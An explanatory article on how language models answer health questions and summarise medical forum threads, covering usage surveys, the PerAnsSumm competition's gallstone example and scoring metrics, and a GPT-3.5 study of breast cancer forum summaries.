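# Language models as sources of medical information: accuracy, anecdote and summaries of health forums

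## What a language model does when someone asks it about their health

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and then adjust them to answer questions in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot of this kind. Google uses a model to write the AI Overview, a summary that appears above its ordinary search results. A health answer is a model's reply to a question about symptoms, illness, tests or treatment. A forum summary is a model's condensed version of what several people wrote in an online health discussion. Both can be wrong, and the kinds of errors they contain depend a good deal on the material the model worked from.

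### How many people use AI for health information

About a third of adults in the United States ask AI tools about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from an AI tool in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, put the share at 34% in June. But they asked whether people ever use a chatbot for any of eight health reasons, so the difference between the two polls isn't evidence of growth.

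Growth is easier to measure when the same pollster repeats a question. In May 2026, a second poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Burke-Garcia (2025), in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, reported that 27% had done so at least once by October 2025. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found that the largest increases since then were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, a broad category that includes building a healthier routine.

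Much of this use concerns decisions about care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of all US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 46% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had asked about the side effects of medication. Users tend to be younger and better off. Among adults under 30, 44% are users, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. Of the users Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people who ask about something they don't know will have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

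Few people rely on AI alone. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had asked a health professional in the past year, and 58% of those who took a physical health question to an AI tool later followed up with a doctor or other provider. YouGov found in July 2026 that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first. But Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor* (2026) reports that in a British poll of 2,083 adults in March, 21% of those who had sought health advice from AI said they had decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot told them.

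These figures probably understate how many people read AI-generated health answers, since search engines can show them to people who didn't ask for them. In April 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 79% of US adults were likely to look up a symptom or condition online, and nearly two-thirds of that group had seen AI-generated responses. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% read the summaries above search results, a figure that covers all topics.

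### Three routes to an answer

Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes a Miami physician, Naheed Ali, who imagines someone typing "tired all the time, what supplements help?" A model can draw its answer from its training, from documents that a system fetches for it, or from a forum thread that someone asks it to summarize.

Training adjusts billions of numerical values until the model's predictions fit the text in the collection. When the model answers the question about tiredness from training alone, it produces the sort of words that tend to follow such a question, without looking anything up. Ali expects a list of iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D, with no prompt to consider thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep) or depression. Each item could be reasonable, and the reader could still go to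 the chemist when they needed a blood test. This is one doctor's expectation, not a test result, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model its free users had in July 2026, had become better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone needs urgent care.

Answers produced this way can also be out of date, because a model has no access to research published after its training unless someone supplies it. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025), which classifies poor-quality output with the help of study participants, includes missed advances as one type. The participants also pointed out that a list can look like a ranking when none was intended. Someone who sees iron at the top may well buy iron first. Because a model produces likely wording, it can also write a dose or research finding that has no basis, in the same confident tone as the rest.

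The wording of a health question can make the answer worse. Someone who asks "What supplements help?", for example, assumes that a supplement is the remedy. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest answered the question as the patient had put it. Ten replies are too few to estimate how often this happens. The physicians also reported that when a patient asks about a particular disease, such as lymphoma, the model responds to that possibility without first exploring the wider symptoms, which a clinician would do. Retrieving documents does not remove this problem, because the same question usually determines which documents the system looks for.

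In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first fetches documents and the model then writes an answer from them, usually with links. AI Overviews work this way, and so do chatbots when they search the web. For the tired person, the system might turn the question into a search, find a health service's page on fatigue, a vitamin seller's blog and a newspaper article, and give the model passages from them along with the question. The answer can then include information newer than the model's training data, and the reader can check it against any linked sources.

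Each of those steps can fail. A search for supplements will tend to find pages about supplements, which may not mention sleep apnoea. The seller's blog may be wrong. The model may present a dose that the health service recommends in pregnancy as suitable for everyone. The model can also use the user's own documents. Since July 2026, American users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but OpenAI warns that a medicine may still be listed after the person has stopped taking it. The model could then attribute a user's tiredness to a tablet they stopped taking last year.

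It is not obvious what a model should do with a false document. A model that always follows its documents will repeat their mistakes, but if it overrules them whenever they conflict with its training, it may reject a new finding that is right, and much of the point of fetching documents is lost. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines this conflict by giving models counterfactual medical evidence, which has been altered to contradict what medicine has established. In one set-up, a model first checks the text for false or dangerous claims. The model that answers the question then receives the result of that check along with summaries of the articles, and has to weigh one against the other.

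To summarize a forum thread, a language model receives a question and its replies, with an instruction to condense them. In PerAnsSumm, a 2025 competition, teams built systems for this task using the same data. According to *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025* (2025), a system first marks every part of a reply that expresses one of five perspectives (information, cause, suggestion, experience or question) and drops whatever fits none of them. It then writes a summary that keeps the perspectives separate. The data came from medical forums and included 2,236 training samples and 959 validation samples, according to *UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025* (2025).

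In a thread about tiredness, "low iron can do that" names a cause, "have you had a blood test?" is a question, and "B12 injections sorted me out" describes an experience. If the system labels the last remark as a suggestion, the summary may read "B12 injections can help", which turns one person's experience into general advice without any sign to the reader that it has changed.

### Why patients use forums, and why threads are hard to condense

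People go to forums for shared experience and quick support, which leaflets seldom offer. In a KFF survey of Americans who use social media for health information, 36% said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences, and 35% wanted immediate information or support. Fierce Healthcare's *SXSW26*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, describes Alex Bell, who learned at 32 that she had stage 3 breast cancer. People on Reddit, a large discussion site, understood what she was going through when her family and friends did not. Bell has moderated several Reddit communities since 2020 and founded one for people who are worried that they have the disease. Health content on Reddit drew more than 11.5 billion views in 2025.

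A forum thread can be useful to its members but poor material for a summary. Suppose a woman writes that she has been exhausted for months. A man with coeliac disease, which can stop the gut absorbing iron, replies that his energy came back two weeks after an iron infusion. A woman with an underactive thyroid says she felt better on levothyroxine, which replaces the hormone she lacks. Another woman says iron tablets didn't help and gave her stomach ache. Someone with sleep apnoea recommends a breathing mask, and two others start discussing which mask packs smallest for a flight.

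The replies contradict each other about iron, and some are about luggage instead. They also come from people with at least three different conditions, none of which the woman who asked is known to have. A member reading the thread can see who wrote each reply and judge it accordingly. On Reddit, members may also be able to see that a reply comes from a medical professional, because communities where clinicians talk to patients typically require the clinicians to show the moderators a medical licence, Fierce Healthcare reports. Someone reading a summary can't see who wrote each reply unless the model includes that information.

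### Terms for what can go wrong

The same invented thread can supply an example for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How well a statement agrees with the medical evidence | "An underactive thyroid can cause tiredness" is accurate, whoever writes it. |
| Faithfulness | How closely a summary keeps to the content of its source | "One man felt better after an iron infusion" is faithful to his reply. |
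| Hallucination | A statement that neither the model's source text nor the medical evidence supports | "Members recommend zinc as a cure for sleep apnoea", when nobody mentioned zinc and it is no cure. |
| Omission | Missing information whose absence could change what the reader believes or does | "Iron helped", with no word of the woman whose tablets did nothing. |
| Misaligned detail | A detail from the source that the summary ties to the wrong person, condition, treatment or question | "The man with coeliac disease recovered on levothyroxine", when it was the woman with the thyroid condition who took it. |
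| Irrelevant detail | A detail from the source that has no bearing on the reader's question | "Some masks pack smaller than others", in a summary for a woman asking why she is tired. |
| Anecdote | One person's account of what happened to them, with no comparison group and no count of people with other outcomes | "My energy came back two weeks after the infusion", which leaves open how often that happens. |

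A misaligned detail is harder to catch than a hallucination. A reader who searches the thread for "levothyroxine" will find it, and must read the whole reply to notice that it belongs to a different patient. Omissions leave nothing to search for, and *Large Language Models as Information Sources* treats them as potentially as harmful in public health as misinformation. They also occur in summaries of research. *FactPICO* (2024), a study of how models rewrite medical evidence in plain language, includes a summary of a nutrition trial that describes personalised advice but leaves out the general healthy-eating advice that the researchers compared it with, so a reader cannot tell what personalising the advice added.

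A summary can be faithful to its source and still be inaccurate. If a forum member writes that vitamin D cures sleep apnoea, then "one member says vitamin D cures sleep apnoea" is a faithful summary of a false post. Summaries of medical literature carry the same risk. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists warned against repeating a source's errors. They also objected to summaries that repeat doses tested in studies but not approved for use in patients. A summary may report such a dose exactly as the source does and still give a patient the wrong number.

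A text can also mislead as a whole even when each line is accurate. *FactPICO* gives an example from GPT-4, now an old model. The source was a study of knee injections for osteoarthritis, which found morphine as effective against pain as triamcinolone, a steroid, and possibly better because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 reported this correctly, then added that if "granny or grandpa" had pain from osteoarthritis, an injection with morphine could help them more. The reviewer called the information "technically true" but marked the addition as non-factual and as bad advice. The addition turned a comparison of two drugs injected into a joint into advice for a family about an elderly relative, without explaining who should give the injection or for whom it would be unsafe.

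## A gallstone thread whose summary names the wrong operation

People who write summaries by hand also attach details to the wrong patient. *Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, 2025) illustrates the competition with a thread from the now-closed question site Yahoo! Answers. Someone newly diagnosed with gallstones asks how to get rid of them without surgery, and three people reply. Human annotators wrote reference summaries of the replies as the standard for the competing models. According to one of these summaries, "multiple people" described having surgery to remove kidney stones, but only one person in the thread mentions kidney stones.

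Naik, Chandakacherla and colleagues (2024) had already printed the same example in *No perspective, no perception!! Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization*, when they released the dataset used in the competition. Neither paper comments on the kidney stones, and the mismatch is apparent only when one compares the summary with the replies. The 2025 figure heavily abridges the two longer replies. The 2024 version also has gaps, but it includes much more of those replies, so it is the better guide to who had which operation.

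### Where the kidney stones came from

The first person to reply suggests a low-fat diet, which might shrink the stones ("I'm not promising anything!"), and says that they have had "the surgery" and it wasn't a big deal. The second asks whether the asker has seen a gastroenterologist and describes ERCP, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube down the throat to reach the bile duct and remove stones stuck there. This person had "the surgery" about ten years ago and felt much better afterwards, despite some phantom pain. The last person, who had kidney stones removed, calls surgery the best remedy and tells the asker that the surgery isn't as bad as it may seem.

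In a thread about gallstones, "the surgery" almost certainly means gallstone surgery, so two people described the operation the asker hopes to avoid and one described a different operation. The reference summary of their experiences merges all three accounts.

| Claim in the summary | Who wrote something like it |
| --- | --- |
| "Multiple people" had surgery | All three |
| The surgery was "to remove kidney stones" | Only the person who calls surgery the best remedy |
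| It "wasn't as daunting as expected" | All three, in different words |
| There may be "post-operative discomfort" | Only the person who describes ERCP |
| The relief from the original pain "was significant" | Only the person who describes ERCP |

This is a misaligned detail rather than a hallucination, because the annotator invented nothing. The kidney stones belong to one person, but the summary attributes them to the other two as well.

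An attentive asker would conclude that nobody in the thread had had gallstone surgery and would probably discard the reassurance because it was about another organ, losing two first-hand accounts of the operation they are worried about. A less attentive asker might think the two operations are similar. Surgeons usually treat troublesome gallstones by removing the gallbladder, whereas kidney-stone operations break up or extract the stones and leave the kidney in place, so recovery from one is a poor guide to recovery from the other.

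The annotators' software is a likely explanation for the error. Naik and colleagues adapted a labelling tool to collect every passage of the same kind and join them together, and the annotator then writes the summary. A reader of the thread can tell from the question what "the surgery" is, but in a joined list of experiences the question is further away, and the only operation with a stated purpose is the one for kidney stones. This is still a guess, because Naik and colleagues do not describe how this summary came about. A competing team ran into a related difficulty with models. Pakull, Damm and colleagues (2025), in *WisPerMed @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, found that training a model on the marked passages alone gave poorer summaries, because the passages lacked the context of the question and the full replies. They gave the model both, and won the competition.

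The 2025 figure also omits a warning about ERCP. In the 2024 version, the summary of factual information ends with the warning that ERCP does not remove stones from the gallbladder itself. The asker's stones are in the gallbladder, so the omission could change what they ask a doctor for. The summary of suggestions then lists ERCP as possibly necessary for "complete removal". The reply makes this confusion easy, since its writer first explains that ERCP won't clear the gallbladder and later lists it as a way to remove the stones.

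### Five perspectives and the case for separating them

PerAnsSumm's teams marked five perspectives and then summarized each one separately. Information covers factual statements, such as the claim that most gallstones are made of cholesterol. Cause covers reasons for a condition or symptom, Suggestion covers advice, Experience covers first-hand accounts, and Question covers anything the repliers ask, such as whether the asker had seen a gastroenterologist. The boundaries are loose. In the gallstone example, a warning that untreated stones can lead to infection and death appears under Cause, although it describes a consequence.

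The dataset, PUMA, contains 3,167 questions, 9,987 answers and 6,193 summaries, drawn from Yahoo! posts made no later than October 2007. The training and validation files that the teams describe total 3,195 threads, and none of the papers explains why this differs from the number of questions. Three annotators without medical training marked the passages and wrote the summaries. For the competition, the organisers annotated another 50 threads that no team had seen. Twenty-three teams entered, and most used large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

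Earlier systems often treated the answer with the most votes as the summary of a whole thread, so the asker with gallstones would have heard from only one person. Chaturvedi, Bhattacharya and Yadav (2024), in *Aspect-oriented Consumer Health Answer Summarization*, argue that readers want facts kept apart from opinions, and suggest that personal experience may be what attracts people to health forums most. A separate Experience summary keeps personal accounts and makes clear that they describe what happened to particular people, so "It wasn't a big deal for me" is less likely to become "it isn't a big deal". Readers can recognise the difference from the text alone. When Naik and colleagues asked 50 people to name the perspective of unlabelled summaries, the participants were right 93% of the time for summaries by humans and 94% for those by GPT-4, but 71% for those by Flan-T5, a smaller and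 older model.

Sorting statements this way has drawbacks. Two annotators for Chaturvedi and colleagues agreed only moderately well on whether a sentence was a suggestion, an experience, a question or information (Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Naik and colleagues dropped a planned "treatment" perspective so that nobody would mistake the output for medical advice, but concede the remaining categories can still carry advice indirectly.

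A more serious drawback is that sorting by perspective separates each statement from the person who made it. The pooled account of experiences does not show that the writer most in favour of surgery was the one with kidney stones. Sorting this way keeps anecdotes from becoming advice, but it also makes misaligned details easier to produce. Recording the writer's condition next to each marked passage would reduce that risk, and the summary could still be sorted by perspective.

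The competition also gave teams little reason to leave a perspective empty. Pakull and colleagues produced a summary for all five perspectives in every thread. When their system found no replies of the right kind, it used all the replies, so a thread with no personal stories could still get an Experience summary. They called such summaries useless and noted that the rules didn't penalize them.

### How the organisers scored marked passages

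Strict matching gives credit only when a system marks exactly the same passage as the annotator. Precision is the share of the system's passages that match, and recall is the share of the annotators' passages that the system found:

precision = matching passages ÷ passages the system marked

recall = matching passages ÷ passages the annotators marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

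The best of the 22 teams that attempted this part had a precision of 22.05% and a recall of 27.81%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 24.60%.

The strict scores are low partly because a single extra word is enough to lose the match. Pakull and colleagues also found stray colons, spaces and partial words in the annotators' own passages, which a system could match only by reproducing the same errors. Proportional matching gives partial credit based on the length of the overlap. Suppose an annotator marks two sentences totalling 16 words and a system marks only the first, "I had the surgery myself about 10 years ago". Under strict matching, the system gets no credit. Under proportional matching, all nine of its words are correct, so precision is 100%, and it has found nine of the 16 words, so recall is 56% and F1 is 72%. By this measure the teams scored between 41.31 and 75.54. One team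 had a strict F1 of 0.19 and a proportional F1 of 64.27, so it found much of the right text but almost never matched the exact boundaries.

A system can score perfectly here and still make the kidney-stone error in its summary. The sentence about kidney-stone surgery describes a real experience, so marking it as one is correct. It would also pass the additional check for invented text that Pakull and colleagues ran, which found that 92% of the passages DeepSeek-R1 extracted appeared word for word in the replies.

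### What word overlap measures

The organisers scored the summaries by comparing them with the references in several ways. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. BLEU measures what share of the model's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different endings of the same word. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then measures how close the two texts' words are, so a summary can get credit for "operation" where the reference has "surgery".

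These scores are good at detecting a summary that is off topic or misses most of the content, but poor at detecting one wrong word that changes the meaning. The reference summary of the gallstone patients' experiences is 35 words long. A model that copied it exactly, including the mistaken "kidney stones", would get a ROUGE-1 score of 100. A model that corrected "kidney stones" to "gallstones" and copied the rest would share 33 words with the reference and score about 96.

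Rewording lowers the score far more. The summary "Two people had surgery for gallstones and one for kidney stones, and all found it easier than expected" assigns every operation to the right person, but it shares only five words with the reference and scores about 19. Some of that loss is fair, since the summary leaves out the pain, but a complete and accurate summary in different words would also lose points. BERTScore would penalize the rewording less. It would probably also penalize the error only lightly, because "kidney stones" and "gallstones" occur in similar contexts and BERTScore represents them with similar numbers.

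Even two humans who summarize the same material share few words. Naik and colleagues compared their annotators' summaries and got a ROUGE-1 of 0.36, or 36 on the competition's scale. The best team scored 46.90, but on different threads. Part of a model's resemblance to the references may come from stock phrases. The guidelines told annotators to open with wording such as "For information purposes", and *UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025* includes those openings in its instructions to the model.

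A higher overlap score does not guarantee a more faithful summary. Naik and colleagues compared GPT-4 with PLASMA, a system they had built on Flan-T5. GPT-4 scored higher on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, with 29 against 23. But when people rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, PLASMA averaged 3.98 and GPT-4 3.66. The two comparisons used different samples of threads, so they are not exactly comparable.

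### What the factuality scores measure

AlignScore and SummaC are meant to catch what word overlap misses. Agustoslu (2025), in *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025*, gives the formula for AlignScore. Write x₁ to xₙ for the sentences of the summary and y₁ to yₘ for chunks of the text used to check them, each about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A trained model gives every pair a score s(xᵢ, yⱼ) for how well the chunk supports the sentence. Then

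AlignScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Each summary sentence gets the score of the chunk that best supports it, and the final score is the average across sentences. SummaC compares individual sentences in pairs. A model estimates whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and a small neural network combines these estimates into a score for each summary sentence.

The teams disagree about which text the organisers checked the summaries against. *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025* names the original replies. This matches AlignScore's normal use as described in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). Agustoslu, Pakull and colleagues and the UMB team all name the reference summary. Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which text was used.

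When summaries are scored against a reference, an error in the reference counts as correct. A model that writes "kidney stones" matches the reference, while one that correctly writes "gallstones" appears to have made something up. Training on flawed references makes this worse because the model learns to produce similar errors.

Checking the summary against the replies is better, but it may not catch the error either. With AlignScore, a claim needs support from only one chunk, and one person did have kidney stones removed. The word "multiple" should lower the score, but the two gallstone patients' accounts don't lower it further. SummaC compares sentences one pair at a time, and "I've had the surgery" doesn't contradict anything about kidney stones when it is read without the question.

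The teams' factuality scores, averaged over the two measures, ranged from 27.02 to 38.64. These are not percentages of true statements, so a score of 38.64 does not mean that most of a summary was false. They are more useful for comparing systems. The team with the highest factuality average was among the five lowest for relevance, the organisers' name for the average of the overlap scores. When the UMB team trained its Llama-3 system further on PUMA, its ROUGE-L, an overlap score, rose from 0.346 to 0.420, while SummaC fell from 0.291 to 0.251 and AlignScore barely changed. When Agustoslu had a larger model first list the important points in a thread, factuality rose and overlap fell.

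Neither measure tests whether the forum posts were accurate. One reference summary in PUMA, from a thread about donating blood, gives the body's blood volume as about five pints and the lifespan of blood cells as about 30 days. An adult has closer to ten pints, and red blood cells last about four months. The annotators had instructions not to add anything to the thread's content, so they could not correct the figures. GPT-4, Flan-T5 and PLASMA all repeated both. The claims appear under the heading Information and would count as factual if checked against either the replies or the reference.

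### What human readers add

A person who reads the replies alongside the summary can notice when the summary names the wrong organ. One annotator rated the five highest-ranked teams' summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Agarwal and colleagues report that 15 summaries were rated, which must mean 15 per team, because averages such as 4.47 would otherwise be impossible. Team averages ranged from 3.93 to 4.67 for consistency (whether the summary follows logically from the replies) and from 3.73 to 4.33 for relevance (here, freedom from padding and repetition). The organisers complained of elaborate and unrelated content.

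Averages like these can hide a serious mistake in the summary a patient happens to read. A team with fourteen summaries rated 5 and one rated 1 would average 4.73, higher than any team's actual score for consistency.

Human raters in Naik and colleagues' study scored the reference summaries highly, at 4.75 for faithfulness and 4.21 for consistency. That suggests the kidney-stone error is not typical, but neither paper reports how often a reference attributes a detail to the wrong person. Writing more than one reference for each thread would help expose such errors, since a second annotator might well have written "gallstones". It would also make automatic scores more trustworthy. *References Matter* (2025) tested these scores on summaries of many kinds of text and found that they tended to agree better with human judgments as the number of references grew. Few scores both agreed reasonably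 well with human judgments and stayed stable when the references changed, especially for text by large language models.

Researchers were still using PUMA in September 2026. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026), a model scores each sentence in a thread from 0 to 1 for how well it expresses a chosen perspective. A system that showed readers the highest-scoring sentences verbatim would avoid the annotator's mistake of rewriting three operations as one, but it would still have to explain what "the surgery" was for.

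## Breast cancer forum posts summarised by GPT-3.5

A thread in PUMA has about three replies, all to the same question. Someone who wants to know what patients say about a drug has to gather posts from many threads, and then read each one without the question it answered. In *Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models* (JMIR Medical Informatics, April 2025), Nair, Hartung and colleagues from Bielefeld University and the company Semalytix tested whether language models could condense such collections. They wrote for drug developers and trial designers, though a patient could ask a chatbot for the same kind of summary.

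### How the posts became summaries

The team collected posts that breast cancer patients wrote between August 2016 and July 2022 on forums such as breastcancer.org and Macmillan Cancer Support. Software removed names and addresses and marked every symptom and treatment. The resulting dataset had 145,460 documents from 1,146 patients, about 127 per patient.

The team then made a collection for each of 127 topics (8 common symptoms and 119 treatments), pooling the documents that mentioned the topic at least once. A post that named three drugs went into three collections. The collections held between 1 and 44 documents, with a median of 12. Even if every collection had held 44, together they would have held only 5,588 documents, less than 4% of the total. The team doesn't explain why it used so few.

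One author then wrote a summary of each collection by hand, spending about 3.5 hours on each. Three of these summaries served as worked examples for the models, and the other 124 were the standard for the test.

The study tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, all long out of date, with seven types of prompt. Three types contained no examples, one example and three examples respectively, and three more added hints, keywords that other software had picked out of the posts. With the seventh, the model had to answer four questions about the posts' topics, symptoms and treatments before it wrote the summary.

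Nair and colleagues scored the 2,604 summaries by their overlap with the human ones, using ROUGE and BERTScore. GPT-3.5 did best on most measures. But the full posts, pasted together without any summarizing, scored higher than GPT-3.5 on ROUGE-2 and came within 2.8 points of it on BERTScore. The choice of prompt made little difference, except that asking the four questions first gave worse results.

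### What a cut at 1,024 tokens can lose

The team cut each collection to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 English words, to fit the models' limits. The average collection had 4,199 words, so a model would have received less than a fifth of it, whereas the annotator had the whole collection. Lengths varied widely (the standard deviation was 7,809 words), so some collections may have fitted whole while others lost nearly all their text.

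If a collection has twelve posts of 350 words each and the cut keeps the beginning, the model gets two posts and part of a third. No instruction can then make it include a heart problem that a patient describes in the ninth post, and "most patients" in the summary means most of three people. The cut can also fall mid-post, after "I was told I'd lose my hair" and before "but I never did".

It is not certain how much of the collections was cut. According to the study, GPT-3.5's summaries averaged 446 words, but the model's settings limited them to 300 tokens, or about 225 words, so the two figures can't both be right. If the same mistake inflated the reported length of the collections, the models received a larger share of them than it appears.

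### Four summaries of carboplatin

The study prints summaries for two topics, which the team picked because they had the highest ROUGE scores. One is carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug given through a drip. The posts are mostly about triple-negative breast cancer, whose cells lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on. GPT-3.5 wrote all three model summaries.

| Detail | Human | No examples | Three examples | Three examples and hints |
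| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart damage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hair loss | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hearing loss and tinnitus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower haemoglobin | No | No | Yes, with doses every two weeks | No |
| Use with other drugs | More side effects with Taxol and gemcitabine | Weekly doses with Taxol are easier to tolerate than carboplatin every two weeks | Research is under way | Research is under way |
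| Calcium carbonate | No | Reduces absorption of other medicines | No | Patients use it to manage side effects |

The human summary contains a warning for a patient about to start carboplatin with Taxol, another chemotherapy drug, but the only model summary that mentions Taxol is reassuring. Both statements can be true, since one is about adding a drug and the other about how often to take it, but a patient needs to know both.

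The omission of heart damage is harder to judge. The post that mentioned it may have come after the cut, or GPT-3.5 may have read it and left it out. The human summary could also be wrong. Heart damage is a well-known risk of doxorubicin but not a typical effect of carboplatin. One of the model summaries compares carboplatin with AC, a combination that includes doxorubicin. The annotator may have attributed doxorubicin's side effect to carboplatin, a misaligned detail like the kidney stones in the gallstone thread. The posts would show which explanation is right, but the study doesn't include them.

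GPT-3.5 mentioned hearing loss and tinnitus, recognised side effects of carboplatin that the human summary omits. It was less accurate than the human summary about the disease. Two of its summaries recommend the drug for triple-negative cancer even in patients who are not HER2-positive, which wrongly implies that some of these patients could be HER2-positive. Triple-negative tumours lack three receptors, one of which is HER2.

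The model summaries omit more on the other printed topic, neoplasm (an abnormal growth, here a tumour). The human summary lists fluid retention, severe pain and broken vertebrae, and reports that some tumours returned or grew despite treatment. None of the model summaries mentions any of those complications. One closes by advising readers to trust medical professionals and seek support. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found a similar tendency in open models, whose summaries of life stories made events sound more positive than the people who had lived through them did.

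### An antacid in a chemotherapy summary

The summary written without examples is right that calcium carbonate, a common antacid and calcium supplement, can reduce the absorption of some medicines from the gut. But this is irrelevant to someone asking about carboplatin, which is given into a vein.

Irrelevant details are often true, but they take up space in a short summary and can mislead readers, who tend to assume that everything in a summary of a drug concerns that drug. Nair and colleagues seem to have made this assumption themselves. They credit this summary with describing the "mechanism of action", but the only mechanism it describes is in the line about calcium carbonate.

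The summary written with hints presents the same substance as something a patient might try. It says that patients use bicarbonate and calcium carbonate against side effects and to "improve blood pH levels", but not how many patients do so, which side effects they are treating or whether the remedy worked. A patient who read only this summary could start taking an antacid that, according to the other summary, interferes with medicines. Nair and colleagues treat the passage as useful extra detail about how patients cope.

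How calcium carbonate got in is unclear. One mention of carboplatin was enough to include a post, so the simplest explanation is that someone writing a long message about supplements named the drug in passing. Another possibility is that the software matched names loosely and confused "carbonate" with "carbo", a short form of carboplatin that patients use and that appears in one of the summaries.

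A single keen poster could also be responsible. The human summary for neoplasm lists "acidity" among the problems tumours cause, so somebody in these forums was probably writing about body chemistry. Patients averaged 127 documents each, so one person's theory could appear in several collections. The hints might have made GPT-3.5 more likely to mention the substance, but they can't explain its appearance in a summary written without them. Chance may also have contributed, because the team used a setting that adds some randomness to the wording.

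*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, published in July 2025, measured how common irrelevant details are in summaries of simulated patient records. Clinicians agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings of clinician-written summaries and 40.5% of ratings of AI-written ones. But they also rated the AI summaries better at avoiding important omissions. A model that includes more will mention more irrelevant details as well as more side effects, and telling it to be brief could make it leave out both.

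### How far the authors' conclusion holds

Nair and colleagues conclude that models can summarize what patients write online "accurately and reliably", based on the overlap scores and their own reading of the two topics with the best scores. This evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 could write readable paragraphs covering many of the points one annotator had chosen. It doesn't establish reliability across the other 122 topics, since the study reports no check of those summaries against the posts.

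The paper acknowledges many of these limitations, including the small sample, the single annotator and the way ROUGE-2 favours long texts. It also notes that newer models had appeared since the experiments, and leaves open for later research whether the differences in scores reflect real differences in meaning. The dataset is available on request, so another team could rerun the test with a current model and whole collections.

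### Which faults newer models should remove

The cut at 1,024 tokens is no longer necessary. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, accepts 128,000 tokens, more than twenty times the length of the average breast cancer collection. Older models also tended to overlook material in the middle of a long input, but newer models mostly don't. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions.

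Deciding what belongs in a summary is harder than finding the answer to a question, and a model may still leave out rare experiences when its input includes every post. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on summarising public opinions about subjects such as tariffs. With 1,000 opinions in the input, every model's summaries represented people who considered their view unusual less well than everyone else, by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A side effect that one patient in fifty reports could be underrepresented in a similar way, even though it may be the most important information in the posts.

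Summaries of medical records provide stronger evidence that omissions persist. In *OmitEHR* (2026), 24 of 25 hospital summaries written by a model had at least one clinically meaningful omission that two clinicians independently confirmed.

Even with a longer input, a model can present one person's view as the view of many. In *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences*, Bilalpur, Hamm and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 summarize 50 spoken stories, first one at a time and then by topic. GPT-4 rated the results free of fabrication, and two experts who checked four topics largely agreed. But the experts also found that a summary described "many participants" as stressing compassion when only one had, and that some summaries strayed from their topic. Another summary gave a patient's daily medication as "30 kilos" because the transcription software had rendered "pills" as "kilos"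 and the later steps repeated the mistake.

### Counting posts before describing them

Two newer studies of patient posts avoid some of these problems by having a model label each discussion or post separately, so that a computer can count the labels. *Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment* (Liu and Liu, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label 5,328 Reddit discussions of statins, which lower cholesterol. The model had to support its main labels with word-for-word quotes. Two reviewers checked 50 discussions and rated the labels' accuracy 4.67 out of 5 on average.

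Counts can still understate side effects when different terms for the same one are counted separately. Liu and Liu list ezetimibe and Zetia as separate alternatives to statins, although Zetia is a brand name for ezetimibe. If "muscle pain" and "aching legs" were also counted separately, that might explain why muscle pain, a common complaint about statins, accounts for only 129 of the 1,697 discussions that mention adverse effects.

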